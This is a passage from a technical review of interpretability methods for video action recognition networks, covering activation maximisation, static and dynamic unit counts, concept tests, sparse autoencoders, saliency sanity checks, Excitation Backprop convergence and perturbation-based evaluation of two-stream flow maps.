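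Motion information can also fade after the streams merge. The 2020 version examines a residual network in which the flow stream feeds into a combined stream at four depths. The preferred flow input has clear patterns for layers right after a connection but is mostly noise for layers just before the next one, which suggests that these later layers respond mainly to appearance. A map computed there could be close to an appearance map even though the network also received flow. However, the evidence is visual, and preferred inputs are harder to find by optimisation in very deep networks, so some of the noise may come from the search.

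### The lipstick unit

For the final layer, the method builds a preferred input for a whole class. The one for "archery" includes the long shape of a bow and the motion of shooting. The inputs for "clean and jerk" and "bench press" differ below the barbell, where the shape is upright for the standing lifter and horizontal for the one lying down. The inputs for "brushing teeth" and "shaving beard" are nearly alike, both showing a straight object moving near a face, and these are among the classes the network confuses most.

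"Apply lipstick" and "apply eye make-up" look similar, yet the network classifies both with over 90 per cent accuracy. The preferred flow input for "apply lipstick" contains moving eyes. Feichtenhofer and colleagues suggest that this reflects a peculiarity of UCF101, in which people keep their eyes still while applying eye make-up but move them while applying lipstick. The network therefore seems to separate the classes partly by eye movement, which is not part of applying lipstick.

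Whether an attention map would have revealed this depends on the kind of map and on the clip. Suppose one unit detects a hand moving near the face and another detects moving eyes. The lipstick class has a weight of 1 on each unit. The eye make-up class has a weight of 1 on the hand unit and −1 on the eye unit, plus a constant of 1.

| Clip | Hand unit | Eye unit | Lipstick score | Eye make-up score |
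|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | 3 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Applying eye make-up | 3 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 |

For the lipstick clip, the non-contrastive Excitation Backprop map assigns 0.75 to the hand and 0.25 to the eyes, so a viewer would probably conclude that the network recognised the application of lipstick. The usual contrastive map is the same because the lipstick class has no negative weights for the dual unit to follow. Contrasting the lipstick class with the named rival works better because the hand contributes equally to both scores, giving a difference of 0, and the map peaks at the eyes, where the difference is 2.

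Even that contrast fails in the eye make-up clip. The network's classification is correct because the eyes are still, but the eye unit is inactive and the hand again makes no difference. The deciding point comes from the constant, which has no location, so a map of the difference would be blank everywhere. Such maps mark features that are present and active, so they can miss evidence that consists of something not happening.

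Activation maximisation revealed the eyes without anyone having to choose the right clip or rival class. It did not prove that the network depends on them, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues offer the explanation only as a presumption. The direct test would be to remove the optical flow at the eyes from real lipstick clips. In the example, this lowers the lipstick score to 3 and raises the eye make-up score to 4, so the prediction changes.

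### Weaknesses of the synthetic inputs

The published examples show a small selection of the network's thousands of units, and the most striking ones are the easiest to describe. The longer version notes that units in the middle layers are often hard to interpret. It suggests that the network may have more capacity than the task needs, and that some units may fit chance patterns in the training data. If so, clear examples such as billiard balls and drums make what the network has learned look more orderly than it is.

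The penalties also affect the result. Whether the billiards unit appears to respond most strongly to discs in steady motion or to a burst of acceleration depends on χ, which the researcher sets. Stronger penalties give clearer pictures but add more of the researcher's expectations about natural video. For display, the study rescales the values of each sequence to its own minimum and maximum, so two patterns that look equally strong can represent different speeds.

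Finally, a person has to interpret the pictures, and that interpretation can be hard to check. The network labels 15 per cent of UCF101's cello clips as violin, and the study traces the confusion to the alignment of the instrument. The 2018 version says that the confused violins are not vertical, while the 2020 version says that they are not horizontal. The change may only correct a slip, but a reader cannot easily check it from the synthetic pictures.

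### Counting static and dynamic units

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measure every channel in a layer instead of relying on chosen examples. They call information static if a single frame contains it, and dynamic if it can only be seen across several frames. Dynamic information includes more than motion, since a flashing light changes over time without moving.

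The measurement uses two kinds of video pair. A static pair has the same visual style in both versions, but the frames of one are shuffled. A dynamic pair keeps the frames in order but gives each version a different artistic style, which changes the colours and textures. Kowal and colleagues average each channel over all locations and calculate the correlation between its values for the two versions across many videos.

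A channel that detects green grass should give similar values when the frames are shuffled, but not when the colours change, so it counts as static. One that detects leftward movement should do the opposite, so it counts as dynamic. Values count as similar if their correlation is above 0.5. Channels whose values stay similar under both changes are "joint", and those whose values stay similar under neither are "residual".

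Shape is hard to classify in this scheme. The outline of a hand survives both the shuffling and the change of style, so an outline detector could count as joint without combining appearance with motion. The extension of the study, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, acknowledges shape as a confounder, because an object's motion also reveals its boundary.

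The action recognition networks in both papers take only colour frames. All the single-stream networks contained mainly static and joint units except FastOnly, which samples frames densely and had many dynamic units. SlowFast combines a similar fast branch with a slower one that samples fewer frames, and its fast branch also had many dynamic units. Connecting the fast branch to the slow one raised the slow branch's share of dynamic units by 3.3 percentage points.

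The two-stream networks that take optical flow were trained for a different task, outlining the main moving object in a video. They receive one colour frame and one flow field, so there are no frames to shuffle. Kowal and colleagues instead make static pairs by changing the direction and speed of the flow while keeping the colour frame's style. Dynamic pairs have the same flow but colour frames in different styles.

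For FusionSeg, a network whose streams meet only in its fusion layers, the papers give these percentages.

| Training videos | Early fusion, dynamic | Early fusion, static | Late fusion, dynamic | Late fusion, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS | 34.0 | 25.9 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| YouTube-VOS | 33.5 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet VID | 33.0 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 33.1 |
| TAO-VOS | 33.7 | 23.2 | 26.4 | 25.8 |

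The percentages come from a softmax over the average correlations for static pairs, dynamic pairs and identical videos (always 1), so they are not literal counts of channels. Inverting the softmax for the DAVIS figures gives correlations of about 0.84 for dynamic pairs and 0.56 for static pairs in the early layer, and 0.59 and 0.66 in the late one. The late layer therefore favours static information only slightly. Still, the dynamic share falls between the two layers with all four training sets, which fits the fading motion seen with activation maximisation in a different network.

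By the stricter channel-by-channel count, MATNet, whose flow stream feeds into its colour stream along the way, had the most dynamic units in its last fusion layer. FusionSeg, which has no such connections, and RTNet, which has them in both directions, had more joint units. MATNet was also the best at outlining camouflaged animals, which are almost invisible until they move. Its average overlap with the correct outline was 64.2 per cent, compared with 60.7 for RTNet and 42.3 for FusionSeg.

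Removing units tests whether these labels matter to the output. In a SlowFast network trained on Something-Something V2, removing 70 per cent of the most dynamic units lowered accuracy by 5 points more than removing the same share of static ones. In one late fusion layer of MATNet, removing the most static 40 per cent of units reduced the overlap between predicted and true masks of camouflaged animals to zero. This is odd if "static" means colour and texture, which hardly help to find a camouflaged animal. The altered flow in the static pairs still contains the animal's outline, so some of these units may encode shapes that only the motion revealed.

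A larger share of dynamic units may barely improve recognition accuracy. Kowal and colleagues randomly switched off static channels during training on Something-Something V2. At a low rate, this raised the dynamic share from 10.7 to 56.9 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 54.2 to 55.2 per cent. At a higher rate, the dynamic share reached 80 per cent and accuracy fell back to 54.0 per cent.

The counts show what kind of information a layer contains, but not where it came from, because averaging over locations discards this. A map computed from the dynamic channels alone would recover the location, but the uncertainty about shape would remain.

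### Testing a named concept

In a tennis clip, the Grad-CAM map from Saha and colleagues highlights the court rather than the players. They treat this as a limitation of the method, but the network may have relied on the court. The map alone cannot show which explanation is correct, which is why a researcher might want to test a concept directly.

Saha and colleagues extended a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to video. A researcher collects clips that show a concept, such as a moving racket, and records the network's activations for them and for a set of other clips. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The direction v at right angles to its boundary represents the concept. For each tennis clip, the sensitivity to the concept is

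∇S · v

where ∇S is the gradient of the tennis score with respect to the activations. It is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the score. The final result is the share of tennis clips with a positive value, so it describes the class rather than one clip.

The researchers tested three concepts (a person, a racket and a ball) in a video transformer trained on Kinetics, using 30 tennis clips. For the static form of each concept, they repeated a single image to make a motionless video. For the moving form, they used an object detector to track the person or object and crop it from each frame. The static concepts were hard to tell apart from random ones, especially in the early layers. The moving concepts stood out much more in the later layers, and in the last layer the moving form completely outweighed the static one.

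Compared with a heat map, this is better evidence that the network responds to something in the moving clips. It may not be responding only to motion, because a tracked player also appears in many poses, while a repeated image shows only one. Motionless videos are also unlike the network's training data. The concepts did not include the court, so the test does not answer the question raised by the map. Saha and colleagues also note that other researchers have manipulated the inputs to TCAV to make a concept seem more or less important than it is.

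The network built by Lee and colleagues, which predicts actions through named concepts, allows a more direct test. Each concept's contribution is its activation times its weight for the class, so a user can switch a concept off and see how the prediction changes. One cricket clip was misclassified as table tennis mainly because of the concept "table tennis club". With that concept switched off, the network used its motion concepts and chose cricket. Reversing a clip of someone bowing changed the prediction to "burpee", supported by a motion that resembles standing up.

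Requiring the model to predict through concepts lowered accuracy on UCF101 only slightly, from 88.4 to 87.5 per cent. In a user study, more than 70 per cent of responses favoured these explanations over each of three alternatives. The study shows that people found the explanations helpful, but the interventions are stronger evidence that the concepts affect the prediction.

### Features without names

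Concept tests can detect only the concepts researchers choose to test. According to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), earlier studies of video networks revealed strong static biases but did not establish how the networks represent changes over time. Newer work looks for these representations in the activations. *What, Where, and How* (2026) traces information about camera motion through the layers of video models and finds that the features of successive frames form smooth, curved paths. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) finds that a video transformer can produce identical, correct outputs through different internal processing, which an explanation of the output alone would miss.

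Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use a sparse autoencoder to find features automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few components. Each patch of a frame has 768 activations, which the autoencoder rebuilds from the 64 strongest of 6,144 possible features. Because each patch has its own list of active features, a researcher can display where a particular feature is active, which an ordinary attention map does not show.

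One feature in the examples responds to flat surfaces across many actions. Another responds to "pushing something off the table" and is strongest on the pushing hand. It comes from DINOv2, a model trained on still images, so it must depend on how the hand and table look rather than how they move, even though it is precisely located and named after an action.

The features also flicker because the autoencoder handles each patch separately, so a slight change between frames can alter which 64 features it keeps. A feature for a hand pushing an object might appear in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6. The average correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 for the original activations and 0.277 for the autoencoder's features. Training the autoencoder to give matching features to the same place in neighbouring frames raised the second figure to 0.462 in the best case. This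 training relies on objects staying in roughly the same place between frames, which they don't when the camera moves.

To find out which features carry information about actions, Dokme and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on them and then set its ten most heavily weighted features to zero. For one version trained for consistency over time, accuracy on Something-Something V2 fell from 20.2 to 10.9 per cent, while removing ten random features did not lower it. Removing the top 100 lowered accuracy only to 16.1 per cent, so the effects of individual features do not add up. Because the test applies to the added classifier, it shows that the features contain usable information about the action, but not that the original model would use them to recognise it.

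## Whether a map reflects what the network computes

A map is faithful if its high values mark the parts of the input that the network's output depends on. A faithful map may not match boxes drawn by people. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* reports that in a basketball clip, the smallest part that preserves the prediction may be the backboard rather than the player.

Nobody knows the correct map for a trained network, so researchers test indirectly whether a map reflects what the network computes. They either change the network and check whether the map changes, or change the parts of the input that the map highlights and check whether the output changes.

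### Replacing the trained weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the randomisation test, which compares a trained network's map with the map from the same network after random numbers have replaced some or all of its weights. For example, the linear model 2x₁ + 5x₂ has the gradient map (2, 5). If random weights turn the model into −x₁ + 3x₂, the map becomes (−1, 3). An edge detector would produce the same output in both cases because it uses only the image.

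The cascading form of the test randomises the weights cumulatively, one layer at a time, from the output layer down. Another form randomises only one layer. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set, then compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because the maps they produced changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. This affects how to read the study of selective relevance described above, where Guided Grad-CAM maps agreed best with optical flow, because a map can follow moving objects closely and still depend very little on what the network learned.

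With gradient times input, the signs of the map's values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible. Multiplying by the input copies the input's structure into the map. With a still camera, this method would therefore highlight a moving hand even in an untrained flow stream.

### Why maps from positive-only rules converge

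Adebayo and colleagues did not test Excitation Backprop (EB), but Sixt and colleagues examined its rule and found that the resulting maps hardly depend on the upper layers. This happens because EB multiplies together matrices with no negative entries, one for each layer.

The following matrix gives the chances of stepping from three units in one layer to three units in the layer below.

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 |
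|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| To unit 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| To unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If three successive layers all have this matrix, their product is as follows.

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.271 |
| To unit 2 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| To unit 3 | 0.271 | 0.333 | 0.396 |

The columns are now much more alike, so it matters less where the probability started. With more layers, every entry approaches one third. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction. The layers above can then only rescale the map. Negative entries can prevent this. For instance, a matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates every vector by the same angle, so two vectors at right angles stay at right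 angles through any number of layers.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class using SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The score was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They also sent two random signals backwards from the top of each network and measured how closely they aligned on the way down. With EB's rule, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction) exceeded 0.99 on VGG16 and ResNet-50. Even on a six-layer network, the median was above 0.999999.

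Those measurements extend to the first layers, but EB usually stops earlier, so it multiplies fewer matrices. Convergence is also slower in convolutional layers, where each unit receives input from only a small patch. But in fully connected layers each unit receives input from the whole previous layer, and both the original two-stream network and the VGG16 that Bargal and colleagues used have several such layers. Stopping early is therefore only a partial remedy, which fits the finding by Rebuffi and colleagues that VGG16's non-contrastive maps for different classes were nearly identical at every layer.

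Unrolling a recurrent network's time steps produces an ordinary deep network, with an added matrix for each step. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect positive-only rules to converge in recurrent networks too, but they leave the rate of convergence for LSTMs to further work.

### What contrast repairs

A contrastive map introduces negative values at the top layer, but the layers below still use the positive-only rule. In the three-unit example, let class A start at unit 1 and its dual ("not A") at unit 2. Let class B start at unit 2 and its dual at unit 3. The values at units 1, 2 and 3 then change as follows.

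| Layers passed | A, non-contrastive | B, non-contrastive | A, contrastive | B, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.30, −0.10, −0.20 | 0.20, 0.10, −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.33, 0.21 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.13, −0.01, −0.12 | 0.12, 0.01, −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.396, 0.333, 0.271 | 0.333, 0.334, 0.333 | 0.063, −0.001, −0.062 | 0.062, 0.001, −0.063 |

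Subtraction removes the pattern that all the non-contrastive maps share, and rescaling makes the small remainder visible. But the contrastive maps for A and B also converge. They start with peaks at different units and are almost the same after three layers. A class that started with the opposite contrast, (−1, 1, 0), would end with the signs reversed, so the upper layers still have some influence.

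Sixt and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the formula for contrastive EB. They accept that the contrastive method makes maps more sensitive to the class, but argue that the maps would lose this sensitivity in a network with more fully connected layers. How much of it remains in a two-stream network has to be measured.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses a related idea. It makes labels compete by using the gradients of all the labels instead of only the chosen one, and with this change gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation both pass the randomisation test. However, passing would be weak evidence that a contrastive EB map reflects what the network computes, because randomising the top layer's weights immediately changes the contrast. In the example, that could reverse the whole map even though the lower layers allow only one pattern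 and its opposite.

### Objections to the randomisation test

A trained network and a random one may also produce similar maps because the correct map is similar for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. Both networks may respond to it, so similar maps don't show that the method ignores the weights.

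Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from one of two groups. The maps from random networks marked both halves, while those from the trained network marked only the espresso. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation showed this difference, so guided backpropagation passed this test after failing the original one. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

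The same problem would affect most action videos. With a still camera, the person is often the only thing in the flow field, so trained and untrained flow streams could both produce maps that highlight the person.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Their first argument is that a noisy gradient map can rank above a smoother and more informative one. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, so two unrelated noise patterns score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result on this test.

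Binder and colleagues show that a network keeps much of its behaviour when its upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake, the output cannot depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a moving hand has an activation of 3 and the wall behind it an activation of 1, and both feed a unit through random weights drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. The hand's contribution will be larger in size about 80 per cent of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

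Their occlusion test ranked the methods differently. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how much the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one).

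This does not refute Sixt and colleagues, because blurring a region that matters to every class also lowers the prediction. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that random weights should change an explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether there is any effect, not to compare methods that pass.

### How researchers use the test now

Researchers have kept the randomisation test but changed how they measure similarity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a version by Hedström and colleagues that averages over noisy copies of the input to make the result more stable. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascading test on 565 images but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. It instead compares the rank order of the pixels and the directions of local edges. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three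 layers of VGG16 and treats the result as one diagnostic among several.

Different similarity measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether randomisation changed a map. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the cosine similarity between a smooth, non-negative map before randomisation and the same map afterwards was 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the rank correlation between their patches was negative, and the overlap between their top 10 per cent of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Non-contrastive EB maps are also smooth and non-negative, so rank order and overlap are better measures for them than cosine similarity.

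*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends modified backward rules in general, arguing that their maps represent the input information used in a decision and are not scores for each part of the input. If so, a non-contrastive flow map might correctly show that information from a moving hand reached the output, but it would not reliably show whether the hand supported "archery" more than another class.

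### Finding the part of a clip that preserves a prediction

Perturbation means changing the input and running the network again. It needs no backward rule, so it avoids the convergence problem, and it works on any network that accepts a video.

The method in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, called STEP, searches for a mask M that keeps some pixels sharp and blurs the rest:

perturbed clip = M × original + (1 − M) × blurred copy

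The mask M is close to 1 where the method keeps a pixel and close to 0 elsewhere. For a fixed share of the clip, such as 5 or 10 per cent, the method searches for the mask that gives the chosen class the highest probability. The final map is the smoothed sum of the masks for 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent.

An unrestricted search can keep scattered fragments that score highly because of odd weaknesses in the network. STEP therefore adds a penalty that favours compact regions lasting several frames. STEP slides a small ellipsoid across the picture and through time, and rewards masks whose kept pixels fill it. Without this penalty, the mask may keep a large area in one frame and almost nothing in the next.

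*Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, used such masks to compare networks. On a subset of UCF101, R(2+1)D, which uses filters over space and time, needed 17.0 per cent of a clip to keep its original probability, while VGG16 with an LSTM needed 28.0 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that an LSTM receives almost no information from a frame when only a tiny region of it remains.

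They also tested how well the maps locate an action in time, using 100 kitchen clips joined to background footage. The highest value of the non-contrastive map, EB-R, fell within the action in 57 per cent of the clips, compared with 49 per cent for STEP and 31 per cent for the same search without the smoothness penalty. A method can therefore find a sufficient region without being the best at locating when the action happens.

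### Scoring maps by insertion and deletion

Perturbation can also test maps made by other methods. A deletion test removes pixels in order from the highest map value to the lowest. If the map is faithful, the class probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty clip and adds pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. The score for each test is the average class probability over all the steps.

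The deletion test proved unreliable on video. Removing random patches lowered the probability faster on average than removing the regions that Grad-CAM marked, even though a person could recognise an example clip more easily with the random patches removed. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* attributes this to the holes, which can mislead a network even when they cover nothing important.

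The paper therefore proposes a check on the tests. A test counts as reliable if it ranks the methods similarly from clip to clip and places most of them above random maps. Insertion did much better than deletion by this standard. A consistent test may still be inaccurate, however, since one that always favoured smooth maps would also be consistent.

The insertion scores below are for 7 × 7 pixel patches, and higher is better. The recurrent network is ResNet-50 with an LSTM. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the clip.

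| Method | UCF101 subset, R(2+1)D | UCF101 subset, recurrent | Something-Something V2 subset, R(2+1)D | Something-Something V2 subset, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gradient | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Non-contrastive EB | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| STEP | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

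All the methods beat random maps by a wide margin, so even non-contrastive EB locates useful evidence despite its convergence. No method is best in every case. STEP's lead on UCF101 is partly due to its design, because it searches for regions that keep the probability high and the test measures the same thing. On Something-Something V2, Grad-CAM does far better with R(2+1)D, although its maps have only two time steps for 16 frames. The paper suggests that this network relies on regions that continue over time. Alternatively, the test may favour maps that insert large connected blocks.

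The scores can also rank methods differently from a comparison with boxes around the actor. On the recurrent network, SmoothGrad-Squared scored slightly above STEP for insertion on the UCF101 clips, but it hit the box 38.8 per cent of the time, against 53.1 per cent for STEP.

Training new networks on the reduced clips avoids testing them on unfamiliar inputs. The paper retrained R(2+1)D on UCF101, keeping only the marked 5 to 90 per cent of every clip. Networks trained on STEP's regions were the most accurate, and their lead was clearest when only 5 or 10 per cent remained. This shows that the regions contain information about the action, but a new network may use that information differently from the old one. It might learn to recognise the action from the outline of the kept region.

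### Finding the frames a network needs

Manttari and co-authors perturb time instead of space. Their temporal mask has one value per frame. A value of 1 replaces the frame with the one before it, which freezes the motion, and a value between 0 and 1 mixes the two. The search minimises

λ₁ × (length of the mask) + λ₂ × (changes along the mask) + class score

so it looks for a short, mostly unbroken stretch whose freezing lowers the score as much as possible. A second kind of change plays the selected frames backwards. With frames 4 to 8 selected out of ten, for example, the order becomes 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9, 10.

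They compared I3D with a convolutional LSTM, whose memory keeps the layout of the picture. They trained both from scratch on colour frames from Something-Something V2. On 1,575 clips from 11 classes, the average mask covered 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the LSTM. They conclude that I3D responds to shorter, more specific events.

The paper acknowledges weaknesses in this comparison. The length penalty often kept the LSTM's masks from lowering the score very far, so those masks may be too short. I3D also has more than nine times as many parameters as the LSTM and was more accurate overall, though the two performed similarly on the 11 classes compared.

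Perturbing a clip can reveal much more than a heat map. In a clip of hand clapping, freezing the selected frames lowered I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.026, while playing them backwards left it at 0.999. Clapping looks much the same in reverse, so a network that uses the motion should respond this way. The LSTM's score stayed at about 0.996 under both changes, yet a heat map on the hands could look identical for the two networks.

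### Perturbing two streams

None of these experiments used optical flow as input, and altering flow raises further problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of explanation methods to choices that researchers leave unstated, including implausible inputs and the baseline that stands for missing information. A blurred photograph is still recognisable as a photograph with less detail, but blurring flow changes the movement it describes. Suppose the horizontal flow across a hand in front of a still wall is 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0. Averaging each value with its two neighbours gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, so the edges of the hand now move more slowly than its centre and part of the wall moves too.

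Setting the flow to zero works better with a still camera, because a motionless wall then has zero flow. If the camera pans and the whole background has a flow of −5, a patch of zeros looks like an object moving against the background, whereas a patch filled with −5 would match it.

Freezing a frame before computing the flow is no simpler, because it adds a new movement as well as removing one. If a hand is at positions 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 in five frames, its flow is 3, 3, 3, 3. Replacing the third frame with a copy of the second changes the positions to 0, 3, 3, 9, 12 and the flow to 3, 0, 6, 3, so the hand stops and then jumps at twice its normal speed.

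Testing whether the whole two-stream network depends on the hand requires hiding the hand in both inputs together, because hiding it only in the colour frame leaves its shape and movement in the flow. The altered region must also cover the hand's whole path during the ten flow fields.

The averaged score can hide changes in the individual streams. If a change raises the appearance stream's probability from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the flow stream's from 0.8 to 0.6, the average stays at 0.7. Researchers therefore need to record each stream's score as well as the average.

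### A fair comparison on a flow stream

A test comparing contrastive and non-contrastive maps on a flow stream has to measure two effects, because each kind of map is suited to a different one. For example, a moving hand might add 4 to a network's scores for both "archery" and "javelin throw", while a moving bow adds 3 to the score for "archery" alone.

| Flow removed | Archery | Javelin throw | Archery's lead |
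|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Hand | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bow | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Removing the hand lowers the archery score most, which favours a non-contrastive map that peaks on the hand. Removing the bow eliminates archery's lead, which favours a contrastive map that peaks on the bow. If a study reported only the score or only the lead, its choice of measure would determine which map looked better.

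Both maps should come from the same trained stream, layer and clips, and the test should alter an equal area for each, such as the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of locations. Contrastive maps need to keep their negative values for this ranking, since clipping them may leave too few positive locations to fill the area. A third map that contrasts the class with its closest competing class would also be useful.

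Researchers should replace the removed flow with the value of the surrounding background in each of the ten fields. So that the stream has trained on such patches before the test, they could first train it further on clips with randomly placed patches, then compute all the maps from the further-trained stream. Repeating the test with zeros in the patches would show whether the ranking depends on the fill value.

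The comparison also needs simple baselines. A random map with the same smoothness would show how much damage perturbing any connected patch does. A map of flow magnitude at each location is a stricter baseline. If an EB map does no better than the flow-magnitude map, it adds nothing to what the input already shows.

Some clips should be built so that the region that determines the label is known. Following Yona and Greenfeld, researchers could place the flow from two clips side by side and train the flow stream to name only the action that belongs to a chosen group. Two people would then be moving, but only one would determine the label. As a pass-or-fail check, researchers could randomise the stream's upper layers, using several random draws for each layer, and compare the maps from before and after by rank correlation and the overlap of their top locations.

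Finally, the results need separate figures for still and moving cameras, because moving-camera clips are the harder test of whether either map shows the evidence the network uses.
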